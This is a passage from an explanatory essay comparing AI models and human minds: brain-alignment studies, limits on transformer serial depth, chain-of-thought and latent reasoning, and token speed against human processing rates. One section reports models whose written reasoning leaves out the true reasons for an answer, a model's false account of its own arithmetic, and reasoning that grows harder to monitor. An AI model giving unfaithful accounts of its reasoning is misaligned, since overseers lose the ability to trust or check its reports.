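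On timed readings of stories and articles, the average score was more than three times as high in the first 40% of layers as in the last 20%. At their best layers, the larger models generally fitted the human data as well as the smaller ones or better. Early layers best matched quick responses, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while later layers did better on slower ones, including a brain wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

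A larger model usually has more layers, so one of them is more likely to score well by luck. Kuribayashi and colleagues address this concern fairly well by showing that, in the larger models, typically about 80% of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score from the same family of models. However, larger models still fitted worse in several other languages and on one test in which readers chose which of two words continued the sentence.

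This result fits well with Oh and Linzen's explanation. Predictions from early layers resemble those of a simple model that uses only the previous word, and later layers bring in more of the context. A large model seems to form roughly human-like predictions partway through its layers and then improve on them. However, the model's output depends on the final layer.

### Converging representations

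Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If every capable system comes to organise the world in the same way, a superintelligence should share at least the basic concepts that people use.

Their main test asks whether two models treat the same items as similar. Each model turns every item into a vector, and the researchers find the item's k nearest neighbours in each model:

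agreement = (number of neighbours the two lists share) / k

They average this over all the items. The test can also compare a vision model with a language model by giving the first pictures and the second their captions. Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another by this measure. Better language models were also more similar to vision models.

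Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer representations are possible for models that can do more. They extend the argument to brains, which also have to extract the structure of the world from sights and sounds. They acknowledge that the argument is limited because different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

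Later tests weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise simply because models get bigger. Longer vectors produce more similarity by chance, and more layers give researchers more pairs to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. The correlation between the language models' ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models thus agree more about which items are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are.

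How often vision and language models share nearest neighbours depends on how many items are compared. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raised the number to 15 million, and agreement on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, the nearest match for a picture of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same for both models. In a large set, a vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

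The remaining agreement was well above chance, and it was high for broad categories. Vision and language models both group cars with cars, but they arrange the cars differently within the group. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions closed this gap. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the agreement on neighbours that remained after Gröger's correction also reflects broad categories, because that study used 1,024 pairs too.

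### Testing the link to brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the convergence hypothesis to make predictions about brain data. If brains share the representation that models are converging on, then models should match brain recordings better when they are larger, trained on more kinds of tasks, or trained on images as well as text.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction about images. The study compared three language models with versions further trained on pictures, giving all of them only text. The human data were simultaneous recordings of eye movements and brain activity from 52 people. In two of the three pairs, the version trained on pictures better predicted when readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. But in all three pairs, the two versions predicted activity across the whole cortex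 about equally well. The two measures of resemblance can therefore give different results even for the same people reading the same sentences. In the two pairs that differed on eye movements, the picture-trained version's advantage in predicting brain activity was larger for sentences that evoked more visual images.

Merlin and Toneva instead made models less brain-like and checked whether their command of language suffered. They added a component to predict the brain scans from a model's activations, and trained the rest of the model to make this component fail while still predicting words well. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the scans in scrambled order, so the training would not push those copies to lose information related to the brain.

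They then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the models that had lost their match to the brain did worse. Models trained to match the scans more closely did better than the comparison copies, though not always better than the originals. All the models were small, the largest having about a billion parameters. Results for GPT-2 just missed statistical significance on one text and were inconsistent on the other.

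This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the resemblance themselves. A plausible explanation is that brains and models both represent grammar and meaning, so removing what predicts the brain also removes some of what a model needs for language. If so, some overlap with the brain would help a model reach human-level language skills, but this would not show that better models need to become even more brain-like.

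### Near and beyond human ability

Most of these results fit together if early and late improvements come from different sources. A weak model improves by learning things that people also know, such as what words mean and which objects belong together, which makes it more human-like. Later gains come increasingly from obscure facts, near-perfect recall of earlier text, and visual details that people ignore. These gains make the model worse at predicting human reading times and neural responses, but may leave intact the broad categories it shares with people. No single study has tested this whole explanation.

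The evidence covers little of the range above human ability. Linsley, Feng and Serre compared the ImageNet scores of networks with those of five people who had taken part in a year-long test. Of the networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range and only 4 (1%) scored above it, so the vision data barely extend past human level. Models exceed people by more in next-word prediction, but this is one narrow skill. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested models with up to 66 billion parameters, but these also belong to older families, such as GPT-2 and OPT, and are far weaker than current systems.

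Larger models would not fully solve the problem, because both measures need human or animal data for comparison. Researchers cannot scan a person solving a problem that no person can solve, so on such problems they could only compare machines with one another. Agreement between machines would not show that they think like people, since two vision networks that both rely on watermarks would also agree.

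## How many steps a line of reasoning can take

Two minds could represent the world in the same way and still differ in how many steps they can take in a row. Some jobs, such as counting the votes in an election, can be split into parts that many workers do at once. In other jobs, each step needs the result of the one before. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Extra hardware lets a system do more at the same time, but it cannot reduce the serial depth of a computation.

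Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 5. The ball moves to position 2, then to 5, stays there during the third swap, and returns to 1. Tracking the ball this way takes one step per swap.

Helpers could shorten the job by working in parallel. One works out the combined effect of the first two swaps (a cup at 1 goes to 5, one at 2 goes to 1, and one at 5 goes to 2), while another does the same for the last two. In a second round, they combine their results and again find the ball at 1. This method needs about log₂ n rounds for n swaps, so 1,024 swaps take only 10. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while a network has a fixed number of layers.

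### What one forward pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can solve in one pass. They compared the network to a circuit of simple gates: AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. They assumed that each number inside the network has only about log n bits when the input has n tokens. A circuit can then do everything the transformer does, with a depth that stays the same for every n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰, so the result is:

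one forward pass ⊆ uniform TC⁰

"Uniform" means that one simple program can draw up the circuit for any n.

TC⁰ is broad enough to include multiplying long numbers, but a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that it excludes the game with five cups. With three or four cups, there is a shortcut whose depth never grows, because rearrangements of up to four objects, unlike those of five, break down into simpler operations that amount to counting.

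A wider network has more gates in each layer but no more layers, so it stays in the same class. Extra width would overcome this limit only if the network were wide enough to store the answer to every possible input. Five cups allow 10 different swaps, so a table of every sequence of 50 swaps would need 10⁵⁰ entries.

Under similar conjectures, one pass also cannot solve every set of linear equations or every planning problem exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that these limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, so a network may do well on short ones. More precise arithmetic would not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond practical use.

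Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training fast but leaves few steps that can build on one another. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model runs another pass for every token it writes, so in the cup game it can write down the ball's successive positions, "2, 5, 5, 1", and work out one swap per pass.

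Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that some transformer can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before answering. Then, apart from some technical assumptions:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with about s cells of memory. A chain of t tokens can do at least as much as t steps of ordinary computing.

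| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| About n | All problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup game |
| Up to a power of n, such as n² | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

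Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which the log n tokens in the second row would help. The abilities in the last two rows require idealised attention and a small change to how layers rescale their inputs. The proofs of these abilities show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a harder version of the cup game. Each input token stood for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to name the combined result. Models that wrote down the running result after every token were always right, on inputs of up to 128 tokens. When the researchers replaced these running results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Filler gives the network more positions to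 work on in parallel but no extra steps in a row.

He and colleagues also measured how many rearrangements a model could track in a single pass. Models with two layers tracked about the first 8, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Doubling the layers nearly quadrupled the number tracked, so the layers must combine several rearrangements at a time, much as the helpers do.

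A chain of thought does not make long reasoning reliable. The team gave Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, 62% over four steps would imply 38% over eight, so the model did somewhat worse than a constant error rate would predict. Without the chain, the model never scored above 3%.

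### Depth in networks and in brains

Layers are a crude unit because designers can disagree about what counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count simple operations along the longest path through a network, restarting the count wherever a person can read the result, such as at a written token. They call this measure opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they put it at no more than 11,662 operations.

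Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the length of the activation vector and S the number of tokens in the text. The logarithms come from adding up many numbers, which takes several rounds, as combining swaps does. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 steps. Doubling the number of layers doubles this total, while doubling the vector's length adds only 240 steps. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have gained serial steps mainly by having models write more text.

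In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a similar count for the brain. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise and name an object in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, there is time for about 100 steps in a row. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do most of this work in parallel.

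A transformer with 60 layers has 120 main sequential steps, two per layer. One forward pass therefore takes about as many steps as half a second of perception, although an attention operation is very different from a neuron's response.

The hundred-step argument applies only to quick reactions. Most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so activity can go round the same circuits for as long as a person keeps thinking.

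Deliberate thought also seems to proceed one item at a time. To multiply 47 by 36 mentally, a person has to work out one partial product and remember it while working out the next. People who face two quick decisions at once generally put off the second until they have made the first. Both people and models that write out their reasoning do a great deal of parallel work within each step, but take the steps one after another.

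### How far models get without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested planning within a single pass. Their puzzle is like a map of a town square with several roads of equal length leading out. The model receives a list of the links between places and the name of the village at the end of one road, and must name the first stop toward it. The roads look alike from the square, so the model has to trace the right one back from the village, which takes more steps when the road is longer.

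A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps. After further training on the puzzle, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by showing it examples, managed seven. The researchers counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than guessing, so the models did not necessarily plan reliably at these lengths. Models allowed to write out the path solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after just 20 training updates.

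Training, rather than architecture, limited these models. Models trained on five-step roads could solve roads of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six-step roads never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included short problems along with long ones. Training that scores only the final answer gives a model no credit for a nearly correct method, so models rarely find a long method from scratch. Better training could therefore considerably increase the number of steps models can take in one pass.

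Models can fail even at two-step reasoning. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model may have learned two facts and still fail to combine them when the second fact falls outside the combinations covered in training. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models retrieve the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. If so, the later layers may be unable to retrieve a second fact that the early layers could.

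Models can solve more ordinary mathematics in one pass than these puzzles suggest. When He and colleagues deleted the reasoning of four open models on the MATH-500 problems, the models still answered between 13% and 33% correctly, with the largest model doing best. But accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points for every model, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models solved more problems in one pass, but they still needed the reasoning for about as many other problems as the smaller models did.

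### Reasoning that never becomes words

Written tokens carry little information from one pass to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token holds at most about 17 bits. The final activation vector might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Attention gives later tokens access to earlier activations, but only in layers above the one that produced them. Latent reasoning can avoid this limit by sending the final vector back to the first layer.

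Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. While the model reasons, the last layer's vector at one position becomes the input at the next, without the model picking a token in between. The team first trained the model on written reasoning, then replaced the first written step with a vector, then the first two, and so on.

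Hao and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles that required finding a path through a web of statements. A small model, GPT-2, made fewer errors with latent steps than with written ones. A written step commits the model to one path, but the vectors seemed to hold several possible next steps at once, and the model gradually dropped the bad ones, as in a breadth-first search. Hao and colleagues also cite brain scans in which people's language areas stay largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning, so human thought may not depend on words either. But their puzzles needed at most six steps, and they claim an advantage over written reasoning only for certain logic tasks.

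Latent reasoning has been hard to scale up because it loses the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. In ordinary training, the text already supplies every token, so the network can process all positions together. With latent feedback, the input at position 500 includes the vector from position 499, which depends on the one from 498, and so on back to the start. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) makes the same point about a related design. Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes to train on n latent steps, which is manageable for six steps but not for thousands.

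Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found an approximation that takes less computation. Their model still writes tokens, but it combines each one with the previous position's final vector before the next pass. For most of training, they used ordinary text without feedback. Near the end, they ran some of the text through the network two or three times, and each repeat run used the vectors from the run before, shifted by one position. When they trained with at most two runs, the feedback became unstable if it continued for longer than in training. Using three runs for 3% of the training batches kept it stable.

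Their models had a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They performed about as well as ordinary models trained on 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more computing per token. They also tended to write shorter reasoning. The gain is useful but hardly amounts to a different level of intelligence, and nobody knows whether it would persist in models hundreds of times larger. Feedback lets more information through between passes, but Wang and colleagues note that it does not add serial depth in the long run, since an ordinary model already runs one pass per token. It does increase the depth that people cannot read. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, a thousand latent steps in a row have a thousand times the opaque depth of one pass.

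A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains from extra loops as unreliable, even though more loops should help with harder problems.

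The largest models may nonetheless use looping. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI used it for part of GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, little of Astra's extra ability comes from a deeper forward pass. A fixed number of loops or latent steps, however large, keeps a model within the limits of TC⁰, as He and colleagues point out. To exceed those limits, the number has to grow with the size of the problem.

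### Many attempts at once

Written chains and latent steps both lengthen a single line of reasoning. A system can also follow many lines at the same time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. The system then has to recognise the success, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code. Without such a check, it can choose the most common answer, but this fails if the attempts tend to make the same mistake. Attempts by one model often do, because they all come from the same weights.

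Search uses the same computation more selectively. The system proposes several next steps, scores each partial solution and continues only from the best. Three options at each of 10 steps produce 59,049 complete lines of reasoning, but a system that keeps the five best partial solutions at every step scores at most 150. It may discard the right line early, though, if its scoring is inaccurate.

Neither method removes the need for serial steps. In He and colleagues' version of the cup game, taking a vote among a hundred one-pass guesses at a long game would do no better than chance. Checking a proposed answer would not help either, because the checker would have to follow the swaps itself. Parallel attempts are most useful where good ideas are hard to find but easy to verify, as in much of mathematics. A machine could have a large advantage there, even without dividing the work among a team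 of agents, because a person has to consider alternatives one after another.

### Whether written reasoning reports the real process

If a model has to write out its steps to solve hard problems, we might expect those steps to show how it reached its answer, and some evidence supports this. He and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and made it answer immediately. Given the first quarter, half and three quarters of its reasoning, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The answer already appeared in the retained text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, respectively. So on these problems, the model mostly wasn't justifying an answer it had from the start.

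But a model can depend on its chain of reasoning even if the chain doesn't accurately describe how it reached its answer. The proofs hold for any sequence of tokens, including one that uses words in a private code. When a model can answer a question in one pass, its written steps need not match its actual computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its addition showed. Studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, found that chains often leave out the true reasons for an answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

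Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that chains of thought are readable because models first learn to imitate human text during pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make them less readable, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person could follow the steps. In March 2026 they judged that pretraining still had the greater influence on chains of thought. A system that learned mainly through reinforcement learning could need its written steps just as much, while people understood fewer and fewer of them.

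## How fast a machine can think

How long a line of reasoning takes depends on the number of steps and the time each step takes. Transistors, the switches in computer chips, work about ten million times faster than neurons, so many people expect a superintelligence to think far faster than a person. It is much harder to say how much of this difference would remain in a working mind.

### Transistors and neurons

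*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares the speeds of transistors and neurons. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while fast neurons fire about 100 times a second. The comparison assumes that a computer needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neuron spike.

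1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

At that rate, a machine could do a year of human thinking in 53 minutes.

The 1,000 switches allow for the complexity of real spikes. A cruder machine could treat every neuron as either firing or not and use fixed circuits to determine which neurons fire next. It would run at nearly full transistor speed, but it would ignore differences between spikes and could not learn. With 1,000 switches, a machine could represent a pulse that repeatedly changes strength along its route. The calculation does not include determining whether a neuron fires at all. The supplement notes that scientists disagree about how much computation this takes, but calls it unlikely to need well over a thousand switches in a row.

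The figure of 100 spikes a second is also questionable. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) notes that a single optic nerve fibre can signal an event to within a millisecond. If thought depends on such precise timing, a machine would have to update each neuron 1,000 times a second, and its speed advantage would fall to a factor of 1,000. Even if a spike also took 10,000 switches instead of 1,000, the machine would be 100 times faster than a brain. The calculation is therefore a good argument that physics allows minds much faster than ours.

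The 10,000-fold figure describes an imagined machine with separate circuits for every neuron, all working at once. It is not the speed of any actual system, and the supplement says it does not predict what simulating a neuron would take. Real AI chips have far fewer arithmetic circuits than a large network has weights, so they have to keep fetching weights from memory. A 60-layer transformer has 120 main steps per pass, so at 50 passes a second it takes 6,000 steps a second. A chain of neurons that need 5 milliseconds each takes 200 steps a second, so by this rough count the transformer is 30 times faster.

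### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated from people's behavior across many tasks that humans process about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Take a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If the typist chose at random among 32 keys, each keystroke would carry 5 bits. But English is predictable: after "th", the next letter is often "e". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a character of English carries only about 1 bit on average. The result is:

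2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Fast typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type much more slowly than fast typists. The New York Times (2024) cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Slow fingers are not the whole explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied his cube for 5.5 seconds in a record solve, which gives 11.8 bits a second with hardly any demand on his hands. Zheng and Meister collected similar estimates for other activities:

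| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | About 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits a second that the brain uses to guide behaviour. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. Circuits in the retina compress this to 100 million bits a second or less before it enters the optic nerve.

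The table shows that "about 10" covers a tenfold range, partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites speech estimates of 39 bits a second when researchers count sounds and 13 when they count words.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Meister agrees that the brain might process much more unconsciously. But he told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that he knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably learned or responded much faster through unconscious processing.

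*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains how complex behaviour can come from so few bits. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Practised movements, reflexes and touch control the grip and the position of each finger, and the measure doesn't count these details because they don't change the outcome. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behaviour.

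A person can think hard while producing very few bits of behaviour. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits in 600 seconds, less than a hundredth of a bit a second, and the count is the same whether the move is good or a blunder. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as many as the whole person's behaviour, so the brain does a huge amount of processing for each bit of behaviour. The estimate of 10 bits a second is best read as a limit on how fast people can take in and act on choices, and a machine could far exceed it without thinking any better.

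### How fast models write

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times its standard speed, which must therefore be roughly 54 tokens a second. Other large models run at similar speeds on ordinary AI chips. For example, SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* gives about 40 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.6.

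These speeds are rising quickly. IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026) summarises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's monitoring of commercial AI services. Typical models from outside China averaged 113 tokens a second in August 2026, up from 51 in December 2025. Chinese models averaged 78, about twice their 2025 average. The wait for the first token grew over the same year, reaching about two seconds for the non-Chinese models.

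Specialised hardware is much faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model nearly 7* reports that Cerebras, whose chips OpenAI uses for Ultrafast, ran the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at close to 1,000 tokens a second. More conventional chips can also be fast with smaller models. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports 848 tokens a second for a single session on a rack of Nvidia chips, up from 596 about a month earlier.

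Zheng and Meister's typing calculation also works for a model. At about four characters a token and 1 bit a character, 54 tokens a second is about 216 bits a second, and 750 tokens a second is about 3,000. These are roughly 20 and 300 times the fast typist's rate. StarCraft tournament organisers let machines play against people only if the machines slow down to a rate of actions people can sustain.

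### Why memory sets the pace

To write a token, a chip has to fetch every weight that the model uses for that token. Ordinary AI chips keep the weights in separate memory chips, and moving them takes longer than doing the arithmetic. This sets a limit for a model that writes one token per pass:

tokens per second ≤ bytes the memory can deliver per second ÷ bytes of weights needed per token

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and it generates 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If each parameter takes up one byte, the hardware has to move 49 billion bytes per token, or 3.8 trillion bytes a second. The memory of a single high-end AI chip delivers a few trillion bytes a second.

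Spreading the model over more chips gives more memory bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange results after every layer. Cerebras (2026) points out that beyond some number of chips, these exchanges take more time than the extra chips save. The company instead uses a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, as one processor. A wafer holds 44 billion bytes of memory beside its arithmetic circuits and can deliver 21 quadrillion bytes a second.

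At that rate, a wafer could read its entire memory in about two millionths of a second. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes about 1,333 millionths. GPT-5.6 Sol needs several wafers, but reading even 40 of them one after another would take only about 84 millionths of a second. Removing the memory bottleneck made the model up to 14 times faster. If the advertised bandwidth is right, most of the remaining time must go to other work, such as arithmetic and passing activations between wafers, and that work is now the bottleneck.

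Faster service also tends to cost more. A company can increase total output by fetching a weight once and applying it to tokens for many users, but this makes each user wait longer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much in a mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster.

Reading avoids most of the memory problem, because the model can process thousands of existing words in one pass and use each weight many times after fetching it. Models can therefore read several books in seconds. Writing a 100,000-word book, or about 133,000 tokens, would take 41 minutes at 54 tokens a second. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read it.

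A model can read a book faster than it can reason about it, because it must write its reasoning one token at a time. Speculative decoding, which Cerebras uses for Kimi, recovers some of that speed by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. This works best when the next words are easy to guess.

### A report by a person and by a model

The average typist would need 3 hours 16 minutes just to type a 10,000-word report, and the fast typist would need 83 minutes. At three quarters of a word per token, the report is about 13,300 tokens, which a model would write in about 4 minutes at 54 tokens a second or 18 seconds at 750.

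But both also have to think about what to write. Suppose the person finishes 500 words an hour, including thinking and revising, and the model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of the report. These are illustrative guesses. The person needs 20 hours. The model writes about 147,000 tokens, which takes 45 minutes at the standard speed, or about 27 times faster than the person. At the higher speed it takes a little over 3 minutes, or about 370 times faster.

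The result depends as much on the assumed amount of reasoning as on the hardware. With 100 tokens of reasoning per token of text, the model would need almost seven hours at the standard speed and be only three times faster than the person. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of coding tasks while using fewer tokens than any other system tested. A model that writes half as fast as another but needs a third as many tokens finishes first. The comparison of hours also means little if the person's report is better.

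Finished tasks are therefore a better measure of speed than tokens. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard service, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. These are the company's own figures, but both are well below 14. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, explains why. If a fraction f of the original time goes to writing tokens, and writing becomes 14 times faster, then:

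overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/14)

A speedup of 5.6 implies that f is about 0.88. The other 12% of the time goes to work such as running programs and fetching files. Even a model that wrote instantly would complete these tasks only about 9 times faster unless that other work also sped up. Waiting for experiments in the physical world would limit the gain in the same way.

### How much computation a brain does

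A more capable machine may need a larger network, which would slow it down. On the same hardware, using 100 times as many weights per token would cut a model's speed from 54 tokens a second to about one every two seconds. The speed of a superintelligence therefore depends on how much computation its thinking requires, and the brain is a rough guide to that amount.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method counts signals between neurons:

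10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The average firing rate is much lower than the 100 spikes a second in the transistor comparison because most neurons are inactive most of the time.

Another method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also the upper limit on the brain's operations per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. The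 range is wide, and the estimate does not cover how to write the software.

Current models use little computation compared with estimates for the brain. For each token, a network does about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, this comes to about 8 × 10¹² operations a second for one conversation, ignoring some of the computation for attention. That is just below the low end of Carlsmith's range and less than a hundredth of his central figure. The model writes much faster than a person but probably does less computation per second than a brain, so a machine that thinks better may not be as fast.

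### Energy

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second while drawing up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one chip could match one brain's computation but would use 35 times as much power. The comparison depends heavily on that estimate. If a brain's work takes only 10¹³ operations a second, the chip could do the work of 100 brains at 7 watts each, which is less than a brain uses. If it takes 10¹⁷, matching one brain would require 100 chips and 70,000 watts.

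A person is limited to one brain running on 20 watts, while a machine can use as much power as its owners can supply. Genewein and colleagues mention investment in AI sites that draw a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million brains. A gigawatt could run about 1.4 million H100 chips, ignoring cooling and other equipment. If a mind at human speed needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, these chips could run 1.4 million such minds, or 140 minds at 10,000 times human speed, provided their work could run that fast. Newer chips do more per watt, but there is still a trade-off between the number of minds and their speed.

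### Signal delay in a large machine

A fast mind also has to be fairly small if its parts need to exchange results often. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, or 200,000 kilometres a second. Signals in axons travel at less than 1 to about 100 metres a second. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain.

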